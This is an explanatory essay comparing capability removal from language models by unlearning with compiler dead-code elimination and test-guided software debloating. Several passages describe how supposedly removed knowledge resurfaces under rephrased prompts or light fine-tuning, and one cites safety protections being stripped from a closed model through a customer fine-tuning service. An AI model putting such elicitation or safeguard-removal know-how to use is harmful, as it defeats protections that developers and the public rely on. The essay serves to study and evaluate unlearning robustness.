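# Is removing a capability from a language model like dead-code elimination?

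## The question, and what "removed" can mean

Dead-code elimination is a routine step in compiling, the translation of a program's source code into machine instructions. The compiler looks for code that can never run, or whose result is never used, and leaves it out of the finished program. For instance, if a programmer has fixed a setting named DEBUG_MODE at "false", any line that runs only when DEBUG_MODE is "true" is dead. The compiler can determine this from the program's text, without running it, and deletes the line with no noticeable effect for users.

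People who build language models also speak of removing things from them. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) reported that about one hour of work on a graphics processor was enough to "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". The model was Llama2-7b, which Meta had released for others to use. When asked who Harry Potter is, the altered version replied that he is a British actor, writer and director. The evidence for the erasure was the model's replies to prompts like this one, and there was no proof of how it would reply to untested prompts.

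How closely removing a capability from a language model resembles dead-code elimination depends on what "removed" means. A capability here is the ability to do a given kind of task, however a user asks for it.

### Programs, weights and training

A program is a sequence of instructions with branches, where a condition decides which instruction comes next. Each run follows one path through the branches. A path is feasible if some input causes the program to follow it. Some paths that the branches seem to allow are not feasible, because no input produces all the condition results they require. Code is unreachable if no feasible path passes through it.

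A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training (Llama2-7b has about seven billion). The model turns the tokens of a prompt into lists of numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of them, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A model of this ordinary design uses nearly all its weights in every prediction, whether the subject is wizards or tax law, so it has no separate branch that runs only for prompts about Harry Potter.

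Training starts from random weights and a very large body of text. Each step shifts the weights slightly, so that the tokens that actually came next in the text get a higher probability. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of data. Eldan and Russinovich tracked how fine-tuning changed a model's predictions for the token after "Harry Potter studies". After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" had fallen from 0.22 to zero, to four decimal places, and the probability of "the" had risen from 0.09 to 0.57.

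Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability and keeps the rest. The forget set is the material it should lose, and the retain set is the material it should keep. Ideally, a developer would train a new model without the forget set, but the original training of Llama2-7b took more than 184,000 hours of processor time. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes how practical methods approximate that result by balancing one training objective on the forget set against another on the retain set.

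### Four claims

"We removed it" can mean at least four things:

- *Unreached*: none of the prompts or tests tried so far brought the capability out.
- *Unreachable*: no valid input at all brings it out while the weights stay as they are.
- *Costly to restore*: bringing it back by further training takes much data or computing.
- *Absent from the weights*: the weights help no more with the capability than those of a comparable model that never trained on the material.

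A compiler proves that code is unreachable and then deletes its instructions from the file, so the code is both unreachable and absent. In a language model, a capability can be unreachable but still present in the weights.

Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget chess openings. A tester asks for the first moves of the Sicilian Defence, the Ruy Lopez and a hundred others, and gets nonsense, so the openings are unreached by these prompts. Then the tester types in the first few moves of a real game without naming the opening and asks for the next one. The model continues correctly, which shows that the openings were still reachable. Now suppose instead that no wording works, in any language or notation. Somebody with a copy of the weights might still fine-tune the model on ten openings and find that the other ninety-odd come back too, in which case the openings were unreachable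 but easy to restore. Even if restoring them took a great deal of training, that alone would not show whether nothing was left of them or whether the developer's changes had only made them hard to recover.

With real chess, people have mistaken an unreached capability for an unreachable one. Videos of ChatGPT making one illegal move after another all assumed that it could not play. According to the online essay *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, it could, given the right prompt. A later note at the top of the essay acknowledges that even this was an underestimate, because a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, made consistently legal moves at a rating of around 1800 to 2000, which is good club standard.

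Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, also found traces of Harry Potter in the model that Eldan and Russinovich had published, after running ten short prompts on a home computer. Two of the replies named Harry Potter outright. Asked whether it knew what a muggle is, the model first mentioned a "harry harris series" by Jasper Fforde. When the same question was put without its final full stop, the model named the right series but credited it to Terry Pratchett. Ten prompts and such garbled replies give little indication of how much of the books had survived. But one successful prompt is enough to refute the claim that the knowledge is unreachable, which no number of failed prompts could prove.

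Nor can testers simply try everything. Llama 2 distinguishes 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{45}$ different prompts of only ten tokens each. Prompt tests therefore give no more than a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out. (A compiler faces huge numbers of inputs too, but it reasons from the program's text and never has to go through them.)

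"Costly to restore" has a similar weakness. It depends on the least retraining that could restore the capability by any method, but testers know only the methods they have tried. *Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to play chess. They got much better results when they presented the game so far as one block of notation than when they split the same moves into alternating chat messages. A tester who had used only the chat format would have underestimated the model's ability.

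### Why "absent" needs a baseline

Fine-tuning can teach chess openings to a model that has never seen one, so a capability that comes back under fine-tuning was not necessarily there all along. A model's outputs are not enough to show that a capability is gone, either. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that most evaluations of unlearning look only at outputs, which cannot settle whether the knowledge has left the weights. The fair comparison is with a model that never saw the material.

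Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removal that meets this standard. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R$ everything in $D$ except $F$. Training involves chance (the random starting weights, for one), so the same data can produce many different models, some likelier than others. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as models trained from scratch on $R$. It is approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a stated tolerance:

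$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the model trained on $R$ alone, $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of each, and $\tau$ the tolerance.

This standard is stricter than "absent from the weights". An unlearned model fails it by doing better than the reference on the forgotten subject, which means it still carries some influence of $F$, or by doing worse, for example because it refuses every question that touches the subject. Yoon and colleagues accept that few developers can afford to retrain a large model just to have a reference. They say the others should name the best available substitute or make a weaker claim.

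This comparison is practical for small models. Marosi and Antal (2026) made it in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* for one harmless skill, answering check in chess. They trained models of 9.7 to 163 million weights to predict moves in recorded games. Some models learned the skill and then lost it, either through unlearning or through further training that left the skill out. Others saw replies to check in the games they read but were never trained to predict them. Marosi and Antal then trained all the models to predict these replies and counted the tokens each needed to put 60 per cent of its probability on legal replies. From the same starting level, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as those that had lost the skill.

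In another run, the targets stayed off while ordinary training continued. Models that had unlearned by gradient ascent, which is roughly training in reverse on the forget set, regained most of the skill within twelve steps. They reached 0.81 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 means never leaving the king in check, while the never-taught models moved by less than 0.03. The unlearning had achieved suppression, in which a model no longer shows a capability but its weights still carry what the capability needs. The contrast was less sharp for a grammatical skill in larger text models, where the never-taught models needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as many tokens as the others, but there the removal had never reduced the skill to the never-taught level.

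The never-taught models had also learned more than one might expect. Marosi and Antal trained some on games in which no check ever occurs. Shown the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, against 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models. Such training mainly leaves out the rule itself. A 64-million-weight model trained without the check targets put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal had the king not been in check. At their most advanced stage, models without the check targets picked up the skill with under 1 per cent of the tokens that a new model needs, or 3 to 7.5 per cent counting the warm-up steps beforehand.

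The claim that a capability is absent therefore does not imply the other three claims. A capability can be absent from the weights, in the sense that the model performs no better than the baseline, and still be partly reachable and easy to restore, because the baseline learned much of it from other material. Yoon and colleagues similarly argue that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to answer a question about a fact in the forget set if the retain set repeats that fact.

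### Who needs which claim

Sometimes it is enough for a capability to be "unreached". *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) deals with models that have learned deprecated programming interfaces, meaning functions that programmers should no longer call. Few people will try hard to extract an outdated function call, so good results on ordinary requests may be all a user wants.

A company whose customers can only send prompts, and some of whose customers may be hostile, needs the capability to be unreachable through the whole system, filters included, but it can leave the capability in the weights. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. Whatever those safeguards keep from Fable 5's users is still in the weights.

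If outsiders can alter a model's weights, a removed capability must be "costly to restore" as well as "unreachable". Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning. The same requirement applies to some hosted models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's customer fine-tuning service, though doing this takes far fewer resources when the weights are public.

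"Absent from the weights" matters most to people with a claim on the data, such as someone who invokes a legal right to deletion or a publisher whose books were used for training without a licence. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on a mathematical reasoning dataset that its developer had no permission to use. The model might refuse every problem in the dataset and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it.

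Descriptions of the goal often combine several of these claims. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning should ideally leave a model unable to show the unwanted behaviour even when people try to extract knowledge, in novel situations such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning. The first two conditions concern inputs and the last concerns weights, and a method can do well on one kind and badly on the other. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

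### Unused code and capabilities in use

Compilers and model developers remove things for opposite reasons, whatever "removed" means. A compiler deletes dead code because it is unused, and the shortened program must give the same result as the original on every input. A developer removes a capability because it is or could be used, so the removal fails unless the model's behaviour changes. The new model should differ from the old one on the forget set and match it as closely as possible everywhere else.

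Someone has to decide where that boundary runs. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Eldan and Russinovich faced a more practical version of the problem. Penalising the model for predicting the text of the Harry Potter books would also penalise it for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry", and the model would then unlearn what "my name is" means. Their own method mostly avoided this, and they describe the model's performance on general tests as almost unaffected, though its score on one set of science questions fell from 0.439 to 0.416. That is a respectable result for unlearning, but dead-code elimination must leave a program's output unchanged, so a comparable change there would be a compiler bug.

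The order of work also differs. A compiler shows that code is unreachable before deleting it. In unlearning, the developer changes the weights to make a capability unreachable and has to find out afterwards whether that worked.

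## How a compiler proves code unreachable and deletes it

Of the two kinds of dead code, unreachable code never runs, while unused code runs but nothing reads its result. Wegman and Zadeck, in *Constant Propagation with Conditional Branches*, an IBM paper from 1991, point out that neither kind includes the other, so a compiler needs a separate method for each. This short function in the language C contains both:

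```c
static const int HOLIDAY_SALE = 0;

int price(int amount) {
    int percent = 100;
    int label = 7;
    if (HOLIDAY_SALE)
        percent = sale_percent(amount);
    return amount * percent / 100;
}
```

The function calculates what a customer pays. Like DEBUG_MODE, HOLIDAY_SALE is a feature flag, a switch for part of a program. The programmer has fixed it at 0, which C treats as false, so the discount line, which calls `sale_percent`, is unreachable. The line that sets `label` runs every time but serves no purpose. A reader can spot both at a glance, but a compiler needs a procedure that also works on functions a thousand lines long.

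### From a graph to a proof

The compiler first turns the function into a control-flow graph. Each node is a statement or a test, and an edge joins two nodes if one can come directly after the other. The test on HOLIDAY_SALE has two outgoing edges, one to the discount line and one straight to the return.

In the simplest search for unreachable code, the compiler starts at the entry, follows every edge, marks each node it reaches and deletes the rest. A compiler course at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) calls this step "trivial". It deletes nothing here because an edge still leads to the discount line. To delete that line, the compiler has to show that no run takes the edge, which depends on the flag's value.

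Constant propagation finds the variables that always hold the same constant. Wegman and Zadeck's algorithm, sparse conditional constant propagation, tracks variables' values together with the control-flow edges that execution might take. For each variable it keeps one of three entries: "no value found yet", "always this constant" or "may vary". An entry can only move down that list, so it changes at most twice and the algorithm always finishes.

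Beforehand, the compiler gives each assignment its own name, so that every name gets its value in exactly one place. The first `percent` becomes `percent1` and the one on the discount line becomes `percent2`. Where the two routes rejoin, `percent3` stands for whichever of them the run came through. The algorithm then goes through the function like this:

1. No edge has a mark yet. The caller supplies `amount`, so its entry is "may vary".
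2. From the entry, the algorithm reaches the first two assignments and records `percent1` as always 100 and `label` as always 7.
3. At the test, the flag is always 0, so only the edge that skips the discount line gets a mark.
4. At the return, `percent3` could come from `percent1` or `percent2`. Only marked edges count, so it is always 100.
5. Nothing is left to process, and the discount line never got a mark.

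The compiler can now delete the discount line and the test before it. It uses liveness analysis to check `label`, working backwards through the function to see whether anything could still read each stored value. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) gives a three-step example: set x to 1, add 1 to y, set x to 2. The compiler can delete the first step because nothing reads x before the third step overwrites it. In the price function, nothing ever reads `label`, and nothing reads `percent` once the compiler has replaced `percent3` with 100. The remaining code multiplies the amount by 100 and then divides it by 100. C's rules let the compiler remove both operations, leaving a function that returns `amount`. If nothing else can call `sale_percent`, the compiler deletes that function too.

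Older compilers alternated between constant propagation and removing unreachable code. Wegman and Zadeck's algorithm combines the two and finds more than any number of alternating rounds. This optimistic algorithm starts by assuming that every value is constant and every edge unused, and drops an assumption only when code it has already reached contradicts it. It must run to the end because its findings may be wrong if it stops early. GCC (2001), the open-source compiler project, announced its own version to remove branches "which it can prove can never be taken".

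Wegman and Zadeck prove that no run of the program uses an unmarked edge. Suppose some run did, or that a variable in some run had a value its entry ruled out, and consider the shortest run in which either happens. If that run ends by using an unmarked edge, the edge must leave a test, and the algorithm would have marked it if the entries for the test's variables had been right. One of those entries was therefore already wrong, so a shorter run also fails. If the run ends with a wrong entry instead, the error must come from an earlier assignment, so again a shorter run fails. Both cases contradict the choice of the shortest run.

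This argument doesn't depend on the value of `amount`. An ordinary C integer has about four billion possible values, and the proof covers all of them, so the compiler doesn't have to test any.

### The same flag, read while the program runs

Programmers use fixed flags deliberately, to choose which parts of a program to use, as UT Austin's *Sparse Conditional Constant Propagation* describes. But a shop might prefer to start its sale without having anyone rebuild the software. The programmer then replaces the fixed value with a line that reads the flag from a settings file:

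```c
int HOLIDAY_SALE = read_setting("holiday_sale");
```

The entry for the flag is now "may vary", both edges get marks, and the discount line stays. It stays even if every shop that runs the program has had the sale switched off for ten years. In that case the discount is unreached, but one edit to a settings file would reach it, and nothing in the program's text rules that edit out. (Some tools do delete code because it never ran in tests, which is a much riskier basis.)

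### Why the proof is possible at all

No procedure can identify all unreachable code in all programs. Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, such that $a^n + b^n = c^n$, and calls a function named `found` if it succeeds. The function is dead code, but proving that means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, makes the obstacle general. Take any question about what programs do when they run, where the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer it correctly for every program. "Does this program ever print the word *hello*?" is such a question. If the only line that prints *hello* is the one under suspicion, then it is also a question about whether that line is reachable. (Strictly, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. On a real machine one could in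 principle go through every possible state, but there are far too many.)

Compilers get around this by labeling code either "unreachable" or "keep", and using "keep" whenever they can't tell. An analysis is sound if it never labels code unreachable when some input reaches it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a compiler that never deletes anything is sound. A useful compiler must also find as much unreachable code as it can while staying sound.

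In this line, x is an unsigned integer, meaning a whole number that cannot be negative:

```c
if ((x * (x + 1)) % 2 == 1) launch();
```

The program calls `launch` only if x(x+1) is odd, which never happens because one of any two consecutive integers is even. (When the product is too large to store, C subtracts a multiple of a power of two, which leaves it even.) Simple constant propagation still keeps the call. It records x as "may vary", so it also records x+1, the product and the remainder as "may vary", and it marks both edges out of the test. Recording whether each variable is odd or even would not be enough either. The analysis would record "odd or even" for both x and x+1, and lose the fact that they are never both odd.

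The analysis in effect allows for a run in which x and x+1 are both odd. Because it covers every feasible path and some infeasible ones, it never marks reachable code as unreachable, but it keeps some code that can never run.

It is not hard to write dead code that goes undetected. *DCE-LLM* (2025) assembled 62 patterns of deliberately disguised unreachable code. The checker UCDetector recognised none of them, though it found 22 of 100 cases of unused code. Language models were better at recognising the disguised conditions, but a compiler could not safely delete a line based only on a model's prediction that it is dead.

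### How much dead code real compilers miss

Theodoridis and colleagues describe a way to measure how much dead code compilers miss in *Finding Missed Optimizations through the Lens of Dead Code Elimination* (2022). They put a marker in every block of a program (a stretch of code without branches). Each marker is a call to a function whose contents the compiler cannot inspect. Because the function might do anything, the compiler may remove the call only if it has shown that the block can never run. If a dead block's marker remains in the finished machine code, the compiler missed that block.

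This requires knowing which blocks are dead, which no procedure can determine in general. The test programs avoid the problem by taking no input and behaving the same way every time. A single run of such a program shows everything it can ever do (Theodoridis and Su, 2024, *Refined Input, Degraded Output*), so in this special case a test amounts to a proof.

*DCE-Artifact源码实验* (2022) describes a run of the 2022 study's software and gives figures for 10,000 randomly generated C programs, which contain about 2.8 million dead blocks in total. The two compilers are GCC and its main open-source rival, LLVM.

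| Optimisation level | Dead blocks GCC missed | Dead blocks LLVM missed |
|---|---|---|
| O0 (almost none) | 85.21% | 83.82% |
| O1 | 8.18% | 5.20% |
| O2 | 5.66% | 4.35% |
| O3 (most aggressive) | 5.60% | 4.31% |

The compiler missed many of the blocks at O3 only because it had also kept a dead block leading to them. Excluding these, the miss rates fall to about 1.5 per cent or less. LLVM also missed 456 blocks at O3 that it had removed at a lower optimization level. Randomly generated programs are unlike the code people write, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary software.

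The 2022 study led to 84 bug reports, of which developers had confirmed or fixed 62 by publication. According to a paper at the programming conference SPLASH (2026), even mature compilers such as GCC and LLVM still often miss chances to optimise.

Giving a compiler more information about a program can make its output worse. Theodoridis and Su describe a small program that GCC compiled to five machine instructions. When they added the true statement that a certain variable always lies between 1 and 65,535, GCC produced dozens of instructions, though the longer program still worked correctly. They reported 59 such cases in the two compilers.

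### When a compiler deletes live code

Compilers sometimes make a much worse error and delete code that some input reaches. *Beyond a Joke* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such cases in GCC and LLVM and found two, both in LLVM. In its worked example, a program reads a number from the user and does something unusual only if that number is 153. It then calls a function that loops for ever, so the line after the call can never run. LLVM 11 wrongly treated the endless call as dead and deleted it. On input 153, the compiled program then ran the line that should have been unreachable.

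Random testing would probably not have found 153. Tu and colleagues compiled each program with two versions of the same compiler, looked for blocks that only one version had kept, and used a solver to find an input that reaches such a block. They ran this method for 90 hours in each of four set-ups. Two well-known random test-program generators found no such errors in the same set-ups and running time.

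Wegman and Zadeck's theorem does not rule out this sort of bug, because it concerns an algorithm on paper, and a compiler is a large program with hundreds of interacting steps. A verified compiler has a computer-checked proof about its own code. *Mechanized semantics* develops dead-code elimination with such a proof for a small teaching language. CompCert is a verified compiler for most of C. Its central theorem is that if the rules of C define a source program's behaviour and CompCert compiles it without reporting an error, the resulting assembly code behaves in a way the source program allows. A deletion that made the program behave in any other way would contradict the theorem. The theorem does not guarantee that CompCert finds all the dead code, and it does not cover the separate tools that turn assembly code into a finished file.

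### What the guarantee depends on

The compiler must know every point where a run can enter the code. A complete application usually has one. A run can enter a library, which is a collection of functions for other programs to use, through any of its public functions, and any of them might have a caller somewhere. *ASE 2026 Corpus* reports a trial of dead-function removal on 2,603 packages in the language Rust. All but 65 were libraries, and the compiler's own option for removing dead functions does nothing on libraries because they have no entry function to start from.

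The compiler's proof also depends on the rules of the language holding wherever the program runs. A University of Rochester course describes a Linux kernel function that reads data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer is null, meaning it points to nothing. C does not define what happens when a program reads through a null pointer, so a compiler may assume that this never happens. The check can then never find a null pointer, so the compiler deletes it as dead code. In the kernel, however, an attacker could sometimes make a read through a null pointer succeed, and the deleted check had been the only protection against this.

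Finally, the program must not load new code while it runs or look up functions by name in a way the compiler cannot follow. JavaScript, the language of web pages, makes this condition hard to meet. For example, `actions[name]()` calls the function in `actions` whose name is stored in `name`. The user may have just typed that name, so the program's text may not show which function the line calls.

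JavaScript developers use tree shaking to make downloads smaller. A tool starts from the application's main file, follows the import statements, which give fixed names, and leaves out whatever nothing imports. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) applies a similar idea to single functions. Its tool, Lacuna, builds a graph of which functions call which and looks for functions that cannot be reached from the program's starting point. The paper calls these functions "presumed dead", a fair term because the graph could miss a call that looks up a function by name. Lacuna removes them entirely at its most aggressive setting and only lists them for a developer to review at its most cautious.

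### The password that stays in memory

Even with all these conditions met, the guarantee covers only what the language counts as the program's behaviour. This function asks for a password, checks it and then tries to wipe it:

```c
void log_in(void) {
    char password[64];
    read_password(password);
    check_password(password);
    memset(password, 0, sizeof password);
}
```

The last line overwrites the password with zeros. Nothing reads those zeros before the function ends, so liveness analysis identifies the line as a dead store, and the compiler may delete it. The password then stays in memory until something else overwrites it. An attacker who obtains a copy of the memory, for instance from a crash report, may find it.

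The compiler is allowed to delete the wipe because C defines a program's behaviour by such things as its output, not by what it leaves in unused memory. CompCert's theorem would permit the same deletion. A programmer who wants the wipe to happen has to use a form that the compiler must keep, such as the function `memset_explicit`, which the 2023 edition of C added for this purpose.

The leftover password resembles a suppressed capability in an open-weight model. Ordinary use of the program will not reveal the password, but someone who can examine the memory directly can read it without going through the program.

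### Programs that run other people's code

An interpreter is a program that takes another program as input and runs it. Web browsers, for example, contain one for JavaScript. Suppose an interpreter's developers prove that nothing in it still calls its built-in function for sorting lists, and then delete the function. A user can still sort a list by typing in a ten-line sorting program, which the interpreter will run.

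The proof was correct, but it covered only one piece of the interpreter's code, and the ability to sort never depended on that piece alone. Any interpreter that can compare two values, move them and repeat a step can sort. To remove the ability, the developers would have to remove one of those basic operations, which would also break most other programs. Nor could they reliably screen out users' sorting programs, because whether a program sorts its input depends on what the program does, and by Rice's theorem no screen can judge that correctly for every program. A screen that blocked every sorting program would also block some that don't sort.

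A language model's prompt can have a similar effect. A model that has lost all knowledge of the Sicilian Defence can still play it if the user pastes in the moves with an explanation and the model can still follow instructions about chess.

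## Deleting program code because the tests never ran it

Software debloating removes more than a compiler is allowed to, including working features that a particular group of users doesn't use, such as holiday discounts in a shop that never holds a sale. The aim is mostly to leave attackers less code to exploit. *Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of tar, a Linux program that packs files into archives. The standard version has 97 command-line options and 13,227 statements, while a version trimmed by hand for small devices has eight options and 403 statements.

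In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) distinguish code that nobody needs, such as dead code, from code that only some users need. Compilers handle dead code well, so most debloating tools target features that some inputs reach. Many of these tools rely on tests. In the simplest procedure, the tool runs the program on chosen inputs, records which instructions execute, deletes the rest as unneeded, and checks that the tests still pass.

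### CHISEL: delete, then test again

CHISEL, the tool that Heo and colleagues built, skips the recording and works by trial and error. The user supplies the program's source code and a test script. The script checks that the program compiles, that the wanted features give the right results, and that the program doesn't crash when someone tries an unwanted feature. For tar, one test packs two files into an archive, deletes the originals, unpacks the archive and looks for both files. CHISEL then repeats three steps:

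1. Remove some of the code.
2. Compile what is left and run the script.
3. Keep the smaller program if it passes, or put the code back if it fails.

CHISEL stops when removing any single remaining statement would make the script fail. Most attempted deletions fail, so it learns from earlier attempts which ones are likely to pass. For mkdir, a program that creates directories, this cut the number of attempts from 5,169 to 1,174.

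Heo and colleagues tried CHISEL on ten Unix utilities. They first used static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to remove unreachable code. This left 55,848 statements that the analysis could not show to be unreachable. CHISEL reduced these to 6,111, a cut of 89 per cent.

Under the stopping rule, CHISEL must delete any statement that isn't needed to pass the tests, so gaps in the script can lead it to delete code the program needs. The text-search program grep, for instance, stores the parts of a search pattern in a list and checks whether the list is full before adding another. No test filled the list, so CHISEL deleted the check. Heo and colleagues then ran a fuzzer, a program that generates many random inputs, and added to the script the inputs that caused crashes. On the next attempt, CHISEL kept the check. They report that this process usually settles within three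 rounds, but concede that it "may be incomplete".

The CHISEL project's website less cautiously describes the reduced program as "correct with respect to the given specification" and "therefore robust", but robustness follows only if the checking script tests everything that matters. In *RAZOR*, Qian, Hu and colleagues (2019) ran CHISEL's reduced programs on test cases from CHISEL's developers, and only three of the ten passed them all. One program decompressed files whatever option the user chose, and another went into an endless loop. Qian and colleagues traced some of these failures to the checking script, which discarded the programs' output and counted runs that exceeded a short time limit as passes.

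They also looked at known security holes. CHISEL had removed six, but it had brought back three old ones by deleting the code that fixed them. (Qian and colleagues were presenting a rival tool, though later evaluations by other groups also found serious faults in CHISEL's output.)

### RAZOR: guessing what the tests missed

RAZOR works on machine code, so its users don't need the source. It runs the program on sample inputs and records which blocks of instructions execute and which way each branch goes. It can't simply delete everything else, as Qian and colleagues explain using the example of an image viewer that should still open PNG files but no longer open JPEG files. The PNG code allocates memory, checks whether the address is a multiple of 16, and adjusts it if not. If every test happens to get an address that is already a multiple of 16, the adjusting line never runs. A tool that deleted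 that line would produce a viewer that might crash on a later PNG.

RAZOR therefore looks at each branch that the tests took in only one direction and decides whether to allow the other. It has four rules, and each allows everything the one before it allows:

- *zCode* allows the other direction if it leads straight to code that ran anyway. This adds no instructions.
- *zCall* also keeps a detour that rejoins the executed code, provided the detour calls no function.
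- *zLib* also accepts detours with function calls, unless they call an outside library function that the tests never used.
- *zFunc* also accepts a new library function if it does a similar job to one that the tests used. A square root counts as similar to a logarithm, for example.

The rules are based on the assumption that the more a path differs from those that ran, the less likely it is to belong to a wanted feature. None of the sample inputs for the sorting program `sort` contained an empty line, so the code for comparing empty lines never ran. zCall keeps this code because it is a short alternative path that calls no functions. The assumption is plausible and often works, but Qian and colleagues acknowledge that relying on it can remove necessary code and keep unnecessary code.

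With no rules switched on, RAZOR removed 78.8 per cent of the code in the ten utilities, while CHISEL removed 83.4 per cent. Qian and colleagues then tested RAZOR's versions on new inputs that used the same options with different values or files. Every program failed on some of them, and grep failed on all 38. With the zFunc rule on, no program failed, and RAZOR still removed about 66 per cent of the code.

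Qian and colleagues also trimmed the web browser Firefox, using 25 popular websites as samples and 25 others as tests. Thirteen of the test sites failed without the rules, but none failed with zLib, and the trimming removed 60 per cent of the code. That result depended partly on how the sites were split. When they repeated the zLib experiment with 20 other random splits of the same 50 sites, at least one test site failed in 14 of the splits, though no split had more than two failures.

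In those cases Firefox stopped with a warning. RAZOR redirects any attempt to enter removed code to a routine that ends the program. CHISEL adds no such routine, so a run that should have entered deleted code may continue with whatever code comes next.

### What later evaluations found

Brown and colleagues tested ten debloating tools, including two of their own, on 20 programs. On the medium and complex programs, only 22 per cent of attempts produced a version that could complete a performance test of the features it was meant to keep. They then compared all 90 versions that had passed, including those of simple programs, with the originals on a wider range of inputs. Of these, 25 crashed or gave errors, another 39 still contained features that the tool should have removed, and 26 had no detected fault. For features that only some users need, 6 of 180 attempts succeeded.

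The security benefits were also small. Brown and colleagues counted types of "gadgets", short pieces of existing code that an attacker can chain together to make a program do something its developers never wrote. Most tools made little difference to what gadgets could do, and some introduced new kinds. One clear improvement was that in most of the trimmed programs every gadget had moved or changed, so an attack written for the original program's addresses would no longer work.

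Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, measured the errors more directly by comparing the tools' results with hand-trimmed versions of 11 programs. Two people trimmed the programs independently, and their decisions agreed closely.

| Tool | What guides deletion | Needed code deleted | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHISEL | Tests | 73% | 10% |
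| BLADE | Tests | 71% | 9% |
| Cov | Tests | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Tests and static analysis | 29% | 57% |
| TRIMMER | Static analysis | 6% | 66% |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% | 80% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% | 85% |

The figures are averages over the programs each tool could process. They count lines for the first four tools and functions for the other three, so the two groups are only roughly comparable. "Needed" also includes error-handling code, so 73 per cent does not mean that three quarters of the features broke. Even so, the three static tools rarely delete anything necessary and leave most of the bloat in place. They treat the user's chosen command as a constant, much as the price function treated HOLIDAY_SALE, and rely on ordinary compiler methods for most of the deleting.

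Better tests would prevent only some of the other tools' mistakes. Cov deleted the mkdir code that reports operating system failures, such as disk faults, which no user input can trigger. BLADE removed the locks that stop two parts of sort from changing the same queue at once. Without the locks, sort can still pass every test, because it fails only when those changes happen to coincide.

Testing a half-trimmed program can do damage. The file-deleting program rm has a check to skip the entries "." and "..", which stand for the current folder and the one above. BLADE removed this check and ran the tests to see whether rm still worked. The altered rm deleted the folder of system programs that BLADE's test environment depended on, and the run crashed.

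### How far unlearning resembles this

A sound analysis errs only by leaving dead code in place, but a debloater can delete live code, keep code it should have removed, or do both in one feature. The debloater CovA trimmed the compression program gzip so that it would only decompress, but left part of the compression code behind. If a user tries to compress a file with this version, it deletes the original without writing a compressed copy.

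The evidence for unlearning resembles CHISEL's test script much more than Wegman and Zadeck's proof. The script tests for wanted and unwanted features, much as an unlearning developer tests on a retain set and a forget set. In both cases, the developer has to generalise from these samples to inputs they never tried. Heo and colleagues searched for inputs that cause crashes, and a developer can similarly search for prompts that bring back a forgotten capability. If either search finds nothing, that shows at most that failures are rare among inputs like those tried.

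Unlearning, however, starts from examples of what to remove, whereas a test-guided debloater starts from examples of what to keep and removes the rest. Gaps in the forget set can therefore leave the unwanted capability accessible, while gaps in a debloater's sample mainly remove features users wanted. A debloater can also record exactly which instructions a test ran, but a similar record for an ordinary language model would list nearly every weight. RAZOR extends its sample by written rules, whereas in unlearning the training process determines how far a change spreads beyond the forget set, and nobody can inspect the rule.

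The comparison is weakest on the removal itself. Suppose a debloater deletes the JPEG code from the image viewer because nobody opened a JPEG during testing. That is a poor reason, and the deletion may be a mistake, but the code is gone. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the two source files, and no input can make the viewer run instructions it doesn't contain. The developer needs tests only to check that the remaining features work. A model that has unlearned something by fine-tuning has as many weights as before, with different values. Comparing the weight files shows which values changed but not what the model has lost, so its developer has to test both whether the capability is gone and whether the others still work.

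A debloater may also delete less than its users suppose. RAZOR puts the trimmed program in a new part of the file and leaves the original code where it was, marked so that the computer will not run it. Anyone who reads the file can still recover that code. Brown and colleagues found that RAZOR's versions of the simpler programs were on average 17 per cent larger than the originals. Qian and colleagues describe how RAZOR could remove the original code completely.

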